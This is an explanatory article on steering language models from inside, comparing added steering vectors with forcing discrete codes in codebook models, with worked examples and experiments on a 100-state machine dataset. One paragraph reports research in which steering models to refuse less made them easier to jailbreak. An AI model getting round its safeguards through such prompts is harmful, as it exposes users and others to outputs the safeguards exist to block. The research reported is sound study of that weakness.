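# Steering language models by forcing discrete codes, compared with adding steering vectors

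## What does it mean to steer a language model from inside?

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. People usually control it from outside, by wording a request carefully or by training the model further on examples of what they want. Steering from inside means changing some of the numbers in the model's computation while it generates text, to change what it writes. For example, steering can make a model write about a dragon instead of a picnic, even though the request didn't mention dragons.

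Operators can steer a language model from inside in two ways. The usual way is to take an ordinary model and add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model holds at some point in its computation. The operator chooses how strongly to add it. The rarer way requires a specially trained model, in which parts of the internal state consist of a few entries, called codes, from a learned list. Each code is either in use or not, and the operator steers by switching a chosen one on. Nobody appears to have tried both methods on the same model, so any comparison has to rely on separate studies.

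### From one token to the next

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Within a run, each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding. The list passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and then a feedforward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Each block computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the one that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write layer $\ell$ as

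$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. After any layer, then, $h$ equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token is a hidden state, or activation. In the residual stream it has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

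Attention is the only part of a transformer where one token's hidden state can affect another's. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, each copying information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into that of the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers at all. Such a model could predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it would learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With attention heads, the last word of "the knight drew his sword and faced the" can pick up information from "knight" and "sword", which makes "dragon" more likely to come next.

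The MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one (the original transformer set the negative ones to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as numbers in the residual stream.

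Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block actively removes it. A change to the hidden state at layer 12 of a 24-layer model is therefore available to all the later layers, and attention heads can carry it to later tokens. One small edit can affect the rest of a story, which makes steering possible but also makes its effects hard to confine.

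### Why single neurons make poor controls

A language model usually has no single dragon neuron that an engineer could turn up to make it write about a dragon. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds strongly to several things with no evident connection, so turning it up affects all of them. Looking at individual numbers in the residual stream makes even less sense, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

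The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into a hidden state of two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

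Packing features this way causes interference, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller case that can be worked out by hand. Three features are represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to one another. When one feature is on at strength 1, the readings of how far the hidden state points along each arrow are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. When two features are on at strength 1, each reads as ½. When all three are on equally, the arrows cancel and the hidden state is zero, just as if none were on. Superposition therefore causes little interference only when features rarely occur together, which is plausible for something like dragons, since most text contains none. Larger hidden states also have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows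 exponentially with the number of dimensions.

That large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features still do not overlap. Some of the apparent mixing may also come from how researchers count. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to both river banks and financial banks, and attributes most of the sharing to the word form "bank" rather than to compressed concepts.

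The dispute matters less for steering than one might expect, because a concept seldom has its own neuron, whatever the cause. A usable control therefore has to change many numbers together in a fixed pattern, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. Using steering vectors assumes that an ordinary network already has a suitable direction for the concept. There is good support for this assumption for some concepts and counterexamples for others. Codebook training instead changes the network in an attempt to put separate concepts in separate codes.

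### Two ways to get a dragon

Suppose a model has begun a story about a girl who goes for a walk, and the operator wants a dragon in it.

To use a steering vector, the operator first needs a vector $v$ for dragons, as long as the hidden state. A common recipe takes the average hidden state over text with dragons and subtracts the average over text without them. At a chosen layer the operator then replaces the hidden state $h$ with

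$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

typically at every token as the story unfolds. The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. If $h$ is (2, −1, 3) and $v$ is (0, 1, 1), then $\alpha = 2$ gives (2, 1, 5) and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives (2, −0.5, 3.5). A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from dragons. The term itself once meant something narrower. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, recounts that he and his colleagues coined it for a vector that makes a model produce one exact sentence with no change to its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Most people now use it for vectors that push towards a concept.

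Forcing a code requires a codebook model, a language model finetuned to pass its activations through codebooks. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) introduced the method. Each codebook is a list of $C$ learned vectors, called codes. At each token, the network compares its activation with every code in the list, selects the $k$ most similar, and passes on their sum in place of the activation, so each code is either in the sum or absent from it. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the model has selected codes 17 and 402, which would make the codebook pass on $c_{17} + c_{402}$. An operator who has noticed that code 88 is active throughout stories about dragons can replace code 402 with code 88, so that the codebook passes on $c_{17} + c_{88}$ instead. The operator then forces code 88 at the following tokens too.

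Tamkin and colleagues forced dragon codes in several codebooks of a small model finetuned on children's stories, all at once. In one of the resulting stories, a girl named Lily goes out to explore, flies over some trees and sees a big, scary dragon. The dragon appears some way into the story, where it fits the plot, even though the codes were active from the start.

Adding a steering vector keeps everything in $h$, though a large enough $\alpha$ can swamp it, whereas forcing a code replaces another code and removes whatever that code contributed. Operators usually add a steering vector to the residual stream itself. Tamkin and colleagues put their codebooks just before the point where an attention head or MLP block adds its output to the stream, so a forced code changes only that component's contribution, at least at that layer.

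Training sets the length of each code, and the network learns to work with codes of that length. A steering vector has no natural length, so the operator has to find a suitable $\alpha$ by trial. Tamkin and colleagues count this difference in favour of codes, since nobody needs to try many magnitudes at every layer. But the advantage is only one of convenience, and the fixed length also prevents the operator of a codebook model from adjusting the steering strength.

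### Prompting and finetuning

The simplest way to get a dragon story from a language model is to ask for one. A prompt changes only the input, so its effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. Finetuning continues the training, perhaps on a few thousand dragon stories, and changes the weights. The resulting model stays more likely to write about dragons until somebody trains it again. Adding a vector or forcing a code changes neither the prompt nor the weights, and the operator can stop at any token. However, forcing codes requires a model that has already been finetuned to use them, so the codebook model differs from the original even when nobody is steering it.

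Prompting is similar to steering, since a prompt also works by changing hidden states. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) analysed prompts as steering interventions and found that a prompt shifts the hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Adding a fixed vector with a fixed $\alpha$ shifts them by the same amount at every token.

Prompting is also hard to beat. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. No method that intervened on hidden states got more of the target concept into the text than their main prompting method without also doing more damage elsewhere. The case for working from inside therefore rests on its other advantages. A steering coefficient can adjust the strength of an effect by degrees, which a prompt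 has no direct way to do. Prompts can become less effective over a long conversation. An intervention can also serve as an experiment. Barez and colleagues note that if pushing along a supposed dragon direction produces text about dragons, that is evidence that the direction has a causal role in the model's behaviour, even if it leaves the mechanism unexplained. The same reasoning applies to forcing a code.

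### What counts as good steering

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate two questions about any intervention: whether it alters the property the operator was aiming at, and whether it alters only that property. A comparison of vectors and codes needs a further question about degree. The yardsticks are:

- Precision: does the intended thing change?
- Side effects: does anything else change?
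- Strength: can the operator make the change larger or smaller in a predictable way?

Two examples from Subramani and his colleagues show that steering can do well on one of these yardsticks and poorly on another. They applied a positive-sentiment vector to "the desserts were very bland" in a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Coefficients of 0.5 and 1.0 had no effect, but at 1.5 and 2.0 the desserts became "very tasty". Only one word changed, which is excellent on the first two yardsticks. The result is less good on strength, because the vector had no effect until the coefficient passed a threshold that wasn't known in advance. Pushing "the taste is excellent!" in the opposite direction eventually gave "taste is bitter taste is bitter", which has the intended sentiment but is ungrammatical.

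Side effects are the hardest of the three to measure, because steering might change any number of other things. Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The steered models still did well on tests of general ability and still refused plainly harmful requests. But when the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, they found that steering had made the models considerably easier to jailbreak.

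## How is a model built so that its codes can be forced?

Tamkin and colleagues make a codebook model by inserting codebooks at many points in a trained model and then training the whole network further. This training determines what each code stands for, and people look for the meanings afterwards.

### From an activation to a sum of codes

A codebook compares its input, the activation $a$, with each code $c_i$ by computing their cosine similarity:

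$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\|a\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out the two lengths. The result depends only on the angle between the two lists: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. If $S$ is the set of the $k$ codes with the highest similarity, the codebook's output is

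$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i.$$

Take $a = (0.9, 0.3)$, a codebook with four codes, and $k = 2$:

| Code | Entries | Similarity to $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | (1, 0) | 0.95 |
| $c_2$ | (0, 1) | 0.32 |
| $c_3$ | (−1, 0) | −0.95 |
| $c_4$ | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.89 |

The model selects $c_1$ and $c_4$ and passes on their sum, (1.7, 0.7). An activation twice as long, (1.8, 0.6), has the same similarities and so gives the same output. The activation (0.9, 0.2) points in a slightly different direction but also gives the same output, because the same two codes are still the most similar to it.

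Real codebooks are much larger. Tamkin and colleagues use 10,000 codes per codebook by default and values of $k$ from 1 to about 100. Their largest model, from the open Pythia family of language models, has 410 million parameters (the numbers set during training) and 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. When they put codebooks on the attention heads, each head gets its own, which makes 384 codebooks and 3.84 million codes. The codebook acts on the 64 numbers the head produces, before a matrix converts them into a contribution to the 1,024 numbers of the residual stream. When they put codebooks on the MLP blocks instead, each block gets a single codebook, which acts on all 1,024 numbers the block is about to add to the residual stream.

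Tamkin and colleagues keep codebooks out of the residual stream itself because deep networks are hard to train without an intact residual stream. In the models they use for topic steering, only the attention heads have codebooks. The MLP blocks still add ordinary continuous activations, so the hidden state is only partly made up of codes.

### Training the network around its codebooks

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which here has two parts:

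$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

The first part is the usual loss for language models, $-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The second part is the mean squared difference between a codebook's input and output. Tamkin and colleagues added it because cosine similarity ignores length, so the codes could keep growing and make training unstable. In the example above, the output differs from the input by (0.8, 0.4), for a mean squared difference of 0.4. The second part would correct this by subtracting a small multiple of (0.8, 0.4) from both selected codes. Training treats the activation as a constant in this term, so the term changes only the codes. Without this restriction, the term damaged the network's abilities.

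Selecting the top $k$ codes gives training no usable gradient, so Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which passes the training signal only to the selected codes. A code that the model never selects therefore never improves. In their toy model, trained on sequences of two-digit numbers, most codes were unused by the end of training, and one codebook had only 11 of its 10,000 codes in use. But starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate.

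Training only the codebooks and leaving the original model unchanged would be convenient, because the codes would then describe the model that people already use. Tamkin and colleagues tried this and, with codebooks on the attention heads and $k = 8$, measured how often each model's top guess for the next token was right. For the toy model, they measured how often it moved to a number that the rules of the sequence allowed.

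| Model | Whole network trained | Codebooks only, usual loss | Codebooks only, matching their input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-layer, children's stories | 57.91% | 47.08% | 51.73% |
| 24-layer, Wikipedia articles | 46.16% | 31.22% | 28.35% |
| 4-layer toy model | 96.39% | 58.48% | 43.44% |

The toy model used $k = 1$. The variants were not each tuned thoroughly, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point drop in the large model. Pretraining also matters. The 24-layer model reached only 38.53% when all of it was trained with codebooks from random weights.

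Researchers meet a similar problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite another model's activations as a few active features of varying strength. Feeding the rewritten activations back into the model increases its prediction loss. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that finetuning the model around an existing SAE removes 30% to 55% of that increase. In both cases, the rest of the network can learn to work with simplified activations, but only if it is trained on them.

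### What forcing a code adds and removes

Before forcing a code, an operator has to find out what it does by collecting passages in which it was active and looking for what they have in common. Because a code is either active or not, the operator doesn't need to set an activation threshold. In the 24-layer model, code 7884 of head 12 in layer 7 is active on months after a preposition, as in "in August", and a code in layer 4 is active on years in the 2000s. Tamkin and colleagues could make sense of most codes in their one-layer models, but not of many in the larger one, so an operator has far fewer usable controls than the model's 3.84 million codes.

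Suppose the operator of the four-code example wants to force $c_2$, which is (0, 1). When Tamkin and colleagues force a single code in a codebook, they put it in place of the selected code that is least similar to the activation. Here that is $c_4$, so the codebook now passes on $c_1 + c_2 = (1, 1)$ instead of (1.7, 0.7). The output has changed by (−0.7, 0.3), which is exactly $c_2 - c_4$. The same holds for any codebook and any $k$:

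$$\hat{a}_{\text{forced}} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i - c_{\text{old}} + c_{\text{new}} = \hat{a} + (c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}})$$

Forcing a code amounts to adding the steering vector $c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}$ with a coefficient of 1. Unlike the usual steering vector, this one depends on the input, because the old code is whichever one the model's own activation ranked last.

For a second activation, $a = (0.6, 0.5)$, the model selects the same two codes as before and passes on the same sum, (1.7, 0.7). But this time $c_4$ is the closest match, with a similarity of nearly 1, and $c_1$ is the weaker of the two, at 0.77. So forcing $c_2$ now removes $c_1$ and gives (0.7, 1.7), a change of (−1, 1). An ordinary steering vector would have added the same numbers in both cases.

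The size of the change also varies. When the operator forces the same code, the change has length 0.76 for the first activation and 1.41 for the second. The code itself has a fixed length, but the size of the change depends on which code it replaces. If the two codes are nearly identical, the change is close to zero, which seems sensible because the codebook was already passing on nearly the intended code.

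The amount a swap removes depends on $k$. With $k = 1$, the old code was the codebook's entire output, so the swap discards everything the attention head or MLP block had computed for that token. With $k = 8$, the other seven codes remain. Tamkin and colleagues also tried a stronger version that replaces all eight codes with copies of the forced code. This changes the output by $8c_{\text{new}} - \hat{a}$, which again removes all of the original output.

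Steering with codes doesn't require removing anything from the hidden state. In *Dynamic Latent Routing*, Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026) only add the chosen code's vector, at a fixed scale. Doing the same in a codebook model, by adding $c_{\text{new}}$ and keeping $c_{\text{old}}$, would show how much of the effect of forcing comes from removing $c_{\text{old}}$. Tamkin and colleagues don't report such a test.

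The equation covers one codebook at one token. If the codebook is on an MLP block, the change is added directly to the residual stream. If it is on an attention head, the head's output matrix $W_O$ transforms the change first, so the stream changes by $W_O(c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}})$. Later layers then compute with a different hidden state, and their codebooks may select different codes. When an operator forces codes in several layers, the added vectors therefore depend partly on one another, and no one could write their total as a fixed vector before running the model.

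### How much a codebook lets through

After a swap, the codebook still outputs a sum of $k$ codes from its list, which is the kind of input the later layers learned to use. However, the particular combination may not have occurred in training. With 10,000 codes and $k = 8$, there are about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ possible combinations, and training can only have covered a tiny fraction of them.

The number of combinations also limits how much information a codebook can transmit for one token. The order of the codes makes no difference to their sum, so there are $\binom{C}{k}$ possible selections, and labelling them all takes

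$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil \text{ bits.}$$

Recording which $k$ codes were chosen from a codebook of 10,000 takes 14 bits with $k = 1$, 91 bits with $k = 8$ and 804 bits with $k = 100$. An ordinary activation of 1,024 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16,384 bits.

In a summary for the research institute FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues write that the codebooks shrink the information in an activation more than 100-fold while usually lowering accuracy by less than 5%. The 100-fold figure fits a single codebook with $k = 8$ that replaces all 1,024 numbers, which reduces 16,384 bits to 91, or about 180-fold. But the 410-million-parameter model with $k = 8$ has 16 codebooks in each layer, one per head, and each replaces only 64 numbers. Together they can transmit 1,456 bits per layer, so the reduction is about 11-fold. With $k = 64$, they can transmit 8,880 bits, more than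 half of the original 16,384.

Even an 11-fold reduction is severe. But storage size overstates how much information an ordinary activation carries, because a network may make little use of the last few bits of each number. Cutting each number to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, would leave 4,096 bits. The attention codebooks use far fewer bits than that with $k = 8$ and far more with $k = 64$.

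### The cost when nobody is steering

The codebooks affect every prediction, steered or not. In their 2023 preprint, Tamkin and colleagues measured how much accuracy this costs. They finetuned Pythia on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with and without codebooks:

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 46.68% |
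| 410M, attention codebooks, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks in 16 groups, $k = 64$ | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |

The second row is the model they went on to steer. (Its accuracy is half a point higher here than in their comparison with frozen networks, and they don't explain why.) It loses 3.84 percentage points of accuracy, which leaves it level with an ordinary model well under half its size. The drop is within the limit given in the FAR AI summary if the 5% there means percentage points, but it is 7.6% of the original accuracy. In the loss column, 2.41 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were picking among 11 equally likely tokens, and 2.74 means 15 or 16.

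A larger $k$ recovers about half of the lost accuracy, but then each token has 64 active codes per head, so the hidden state is harder to interpret and a single forced code contributes less to the output. MLP codebooks performed worst until Tamkin and colleagues split each activation into 16 pieces and gave each piece a smaller codebook. That change, along with a higher learning rate for the codes, raised accuracy by six points.

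The one-layer model of children's stories lost less accuracy. Attention codebooks with $k = 8$ lowered it from the finetuned original's 59.27% to 57.91%, while MLP codebooks with $k = 100$ raised it slightly, to 59.47%. The loss may grow with model size, but the stories are also much simpler text than Wikipedia, and two models are too few to separate these explanations. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost by adding codebooks to a current model, which is far larger than either.

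Some of the drop in performance probably comes from restricting features to on or off. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs whose features could only be 0 or 1. These SAEs reproduced the original activations less accurately than SAEs whose features could vary in strength.

But a codebook doesn't have to make a model worse. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to predict a coming stretch of text as a weighted mix of codebook vectors, which the model then adds to its hidden states. Their version of the 410-million-parameter Pythia reached a perplexity of 19.49 on WikiText, against 20.11 for the original. (Perplexity is the "number of equally likely choices" again, so lower is better, but the set-ups differ too much to compare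 these figures with the ones above.) The extra layers in their design may account for part of the gain, but when they gave GPT-2 models two additional ordinary layers, those models usually improved much less. Adding the mix to the hidden state keeps all the information already there, which would explain why the codebook didn't make the model worse. However, the weights in the mix can take any value, so the model has no short list of active codes for an operator to edit.

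Codebooks also slow the model down. For each token, the 410-million-parameter model compares 384 activations with 10,000 codes each. At 64 numbers per code, that adds about 246 million multiplications, and storing the codes takes the same number of extra values in memory. On one data-centre graphics processor, Tamkin and colleagues measured 14.8 tokens a second without codebooks and 4.6 with them. FAISS, a software library for fast similarity search, raised the speed to 7.2, still less than half the original. A 70-million-parameter model slowed less, from 57.5 tokens a second to 37.4 with the same library. Tamkin and colleagues expect approximate search and purpose-written code to narrow the gap further.

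## Does forcing a state code move the model to that state?

Nobody knows exactly what a model's hidden state should contain for ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether forcing a code had the intended effect. Tamkin and colleagues therefore first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. When they forced the codes for another state, the model's next-digit prediction came close to the prediction for that state. But they looked only one digit ahead, and their model often breaks the rules of its data even without steering.

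### A machine with 100 states

A finite state machine is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states, and its rules determine which states can come next. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. Tamkin and colleagues built the TokFSM dataset from a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. When they set up the machine, they randomly picked 10 possible successors for each state, each with probability 0.1.

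The dataset consists of long runs of this machine. Each digit is its own token and nothing separates the states, so the run 42, 95, 12 becomes 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2. From examples alone, the model has to learn which digits belong together, which state they represent, and which ten states can follow it.

The model is a transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Without codebooks, it learns the rules almost perfectly. The machine allows 96.77% of the transitions it generates, compared with 10% for random two-digit numbers. Its loss is 1.179 per digit, close to the minimum of 1.15. That minimum is half of ln 10 (2.30), because each state has ten equally likely successors and is written as two digits.

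In TokFSM, the last two digits of a completed state identify it with certainty, and the rules then give the exact probability of every next digit. Researchers can therefore check whether a code tracks a state, and they know in advance how a successful swap should change the output.

### The codes for states

Tamkin and colleagues analysed a version of the model with codebooks on every attention head and every MLP block. It used $k = 1$, so each codebook passes on a single code per token. They found two useful families of codes in the last three of the four MLP layers (layers 1, 2 and 3, counting from 0).

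A state code is active on the second digit of one state. For example, code 2543 in MLP layer 2 is active on the 0 of state 40. A state-plus-digit code is active one token later, when a particular digit follows a particular state, such as a 9 after state 42. A state's ten successors begin with about seven different digits on average, so the machine allows 686 of these combinations.

Not every code corresponds to a single state. Code 2527 in MLP layer 1 is active on the 9 in both 04-89 and 48-90. It tracks the digits 4, 8, 9 in a row, wherever the boundary between states falls. Some codes in the attention heads are active on any state that starts with a certain digit, and the researchers found no pattern in others.

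To measure how well the state codes track states, Tamkin and colleagues treated each code as a detector of one state. If the code for state 42 is active 100 times and the machine is in state 42 on 97 of them, the code's precision is 97%. Its recall is the share of state 42's occurrences on which the code is active. For each code, they set every neuron's threshold so that its recall matched the code's, then picked the neuron with the highest precision. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%.

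Codes clearly outperform single neurons here, but a steering vector is a direction across all 128 numbers and may separate the states much better than any one neuron. Nobody has reported a comparison of codes with steering vectors on TokFSM. The result is also limited evidence about superposition, because Tamkin and colleagues count 128 neurons in each MLP layer, enough to give each of the 100 states its own. Only the 686 state-plus-digit combinations outnumber the neurons.

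Codebooks don't always produce such clean codes. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) found that the codes were inconsistent in agents that learn to play Crafter, a survival game. TokFSM may suit codebooks unusually well because its states are completely separate.

### Swapping one state for another

Suppose the digits so far end in 4, 2 and the operator wants the model to continue as if they ended in 1, 8. At the token 2, the operator replaces the code for state 42 with the code for state 18 and reruns the rest of the network from that point. The input text still ends in 4, 2. If forcing the code moves the model to state 18, the model should now predict the first digit of one of 18's successors.

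This closely resembles a standard test called an interchange intervention, in which researchers copy part of the hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain networks, scores such swaps by how often the network then produces the output that the theory predicts. In TokFSM several next digits can be right, so Tamkin and colleagues compared whole probability distributions. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$,

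$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}.$$

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) proves that the JSD can't exceed 1. $M(x)$ is always at least half of $P(x)$, so the fraction is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most 1.

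Here is a made-up case with three possible digits:

| Next digit | No swap (state 42) | Target (state 18) | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Before the swap, the average of the first two columns is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Digit 1 contributes nothing because it has the same value in both columns. Each of the two sums is $0.5 \times \log_2 2 = 0.5$, so the JSD is 0.5. After the swap, the same calculation on the last two columns gives 0.054.

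Tamkin and colleagues report a normalised JSD, which sets the difference without any swap to 1:

$$\text{normalised JSD} = \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(\text{after the swap},\ \text{target})}{\mathrm{JSD}(\text{no swap},\ \text{target})}$$

In the example it is 0.054 / 0.5, or about 0.11. A score of 0 would mean that the swap had worked perfectly.

On average over 500 random transitions, forcing the state codes in the MLP layers at the same time moved the prediction almost entirely to the target state. Forcing state-plus-digit codes worked even better, making the prediction nearly identical to the target. This may be partly because the target is simpler, since a state and the first digit of its successor leave only about 1.5 possible second digits on average.

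A random disturbance would rarely produce the right distribution, so this result is strong evidence that the codes have a causal role. Forcing the code in a single MLP layer or forcing codes in all the attention layers had a much smaller effect, probably because several MLP layers each carry the state and the unforced ones keep supplying the old state. An operator who wants to move the model to state 18 has to find and force that state's code in each of these MLP layers.

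The JSD also understates how much probability a swap fails to move. In the example, the swap left a fifth of the misplaced probability on digit 9, but the normalised score was only 0.11. A swap that moved only half of the misplaced probability would score 0.31. So the model could still occasionally pick a wrong digit after a shift described as "almost entirely" complete.

### Only one digit ahead

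If the machine itself moved from state 42 to state 18, its next state would be one of 18's successors. Writing that next state takes two digits, but Tamkin and colleagues measured the prediction for one digit at a time.

Suppose the operator forces the codes for state 18 and the model writes a 7. To choose the second digit, the model has to treat the 7 as following state 18, but in the text it follows 42. The attention heads might read the forced codes from the previous token, or they might read the original digits, which are still present in earlier layers. The operator could remove this ambiguity by forcing the state-plus-digit codes for a 7 after 18. Once the model has written the second digit, the new state is in the text and the model can continue without further forcing.

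Tamkin and colleagues find that each step works separately, but they don't report chaining them and checking whether the model writes one of 18's successors. Their result shows that the model predicts the next digit as if it were in another state. The effect probably extends to whole states if the operator keeps forcing codes, but that would need a separate test.

### When several states share a code

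Tamkin and colleagues write that almost every state gets its own code. They call a code pure if it is active on only one state, or on only one combination of state and digit. Purity is very high in the early MLP layers but declines in later ones.

The 100 states and 686 combinations make 786 cases that a layer might need to tell apart. MLP layer 1 uses 1,027 codes and layer 2 uses 943, which is enough for one code per case. MLP layer 3 uses only 247, so some cases must share a code.

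When two combinations share a code, the digits likely to come next tend to be much more similar than for two combinations picked at random. If only a 5 can follow both "42, then 9" and "17, then 3", the last layer can predict it without distinguishing them. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network first identifies the state and then forms its prediction, so a late code may represent "a 5 comes next" more than any state.

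The same ambiguity comes up in larger models. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained small classifiers to read a language model's hidden state as the model worked through a puzzle. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, the classifiers could recover that candidate 97% of the time, but they could recover the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and type of classifier, the eventual answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate. Information in a hidden state can be about the next few words rather than a lasting state or decision.

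Shared codes do little to impair control of the next digit, because states that share a code lead to similar predictions anyway. They do more to weaken the claim that the operator has selected a state. Forcing a shared code in layer 3 doesn't specify which of several states the model is in, so the codes in layers 1 and 2 have to distinguish them. A test of only the next digit would hardly reveal this limitation. But the swaps can't work merely by overwriting the output at the last moment, because then changing layer 3 alone would have been enough.

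### A model that often breaks the rules

The model with all these codes pays a high price for them. Only 63.65% of the transitions it generates are valid, so more than a third of the time it moves to a state that the machine forbids. Other settings do better:

| Codebooks on | $k$ | Loss per digit | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 96.77% |
| Attention heads only | 1 | 1.18 | 96.39% |
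| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 1.269 | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 1.204 | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 1.183 | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 1.178 | 95.82% |

(The codebooks also vary in size, from 2,000 to 20,000 codes, so $k$ may not account for all of the differences.)

The third row describes the model used in the swapping experiment. Forcing the codes for state 18 makes it behave roughly as it would after reading 18, which includes producing many invalid successors. Tamkin and colleagues describe the target as "the next token distribution for the new state", which could mean the model's own prediction in that state or the true probabilities from the machine. If it means the model's own prediction, the model could get a perfect score however often it broke the machine's rules. In either case, the operator can control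 which state the model acts on much more reliably than which state it moves to next.

The model does better on real sequences than one would expect from the 63.65% figure. Its loss of 1.269 per digit is 2.538 per state. If a model spreads a total probability $v$ evenly over the ten allowed successors, its loss per state is $\ln(10/v)$, and an uneven spread raises the loss. Setting $\ln(10/v) = 2.538$ gives $v = 0.79$, so on average the model must put at least 79% of its probability on allowed successors. Its mistakes may therefore compound when it generates text, because after one forbidden transition it is reading a sequence unlike those it trained on. Forcing a state also produces such a sequence, since a successor of 18 now follows 42 in the text. Steering could therefore work less well over long runs than in the one-digit test.

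On TokFSM, no single model has been shown to have both near-complete control and near-normal accuracy. The model with codebooks only on its attention heads has almost normal accuracy, but it has no MLP codebooks, which is where the useful state codes were found. At $k = 16$ or $k = 128$, the state is no longer in a single code per layer, so swapping one code would replace only a small part of what the block passes on. Tamkin and colleagues report no state swaps for any of these models.

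### Forcing states without a codebook

An operator can also force a state in an ordinary transformer. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from machines with four states. Each state produces one of six symbols at random, and the model sees only the symbols. In the easy version, the state can be inferred fairly well from the symbols, while in the hard version all the states produce much the same symbols.

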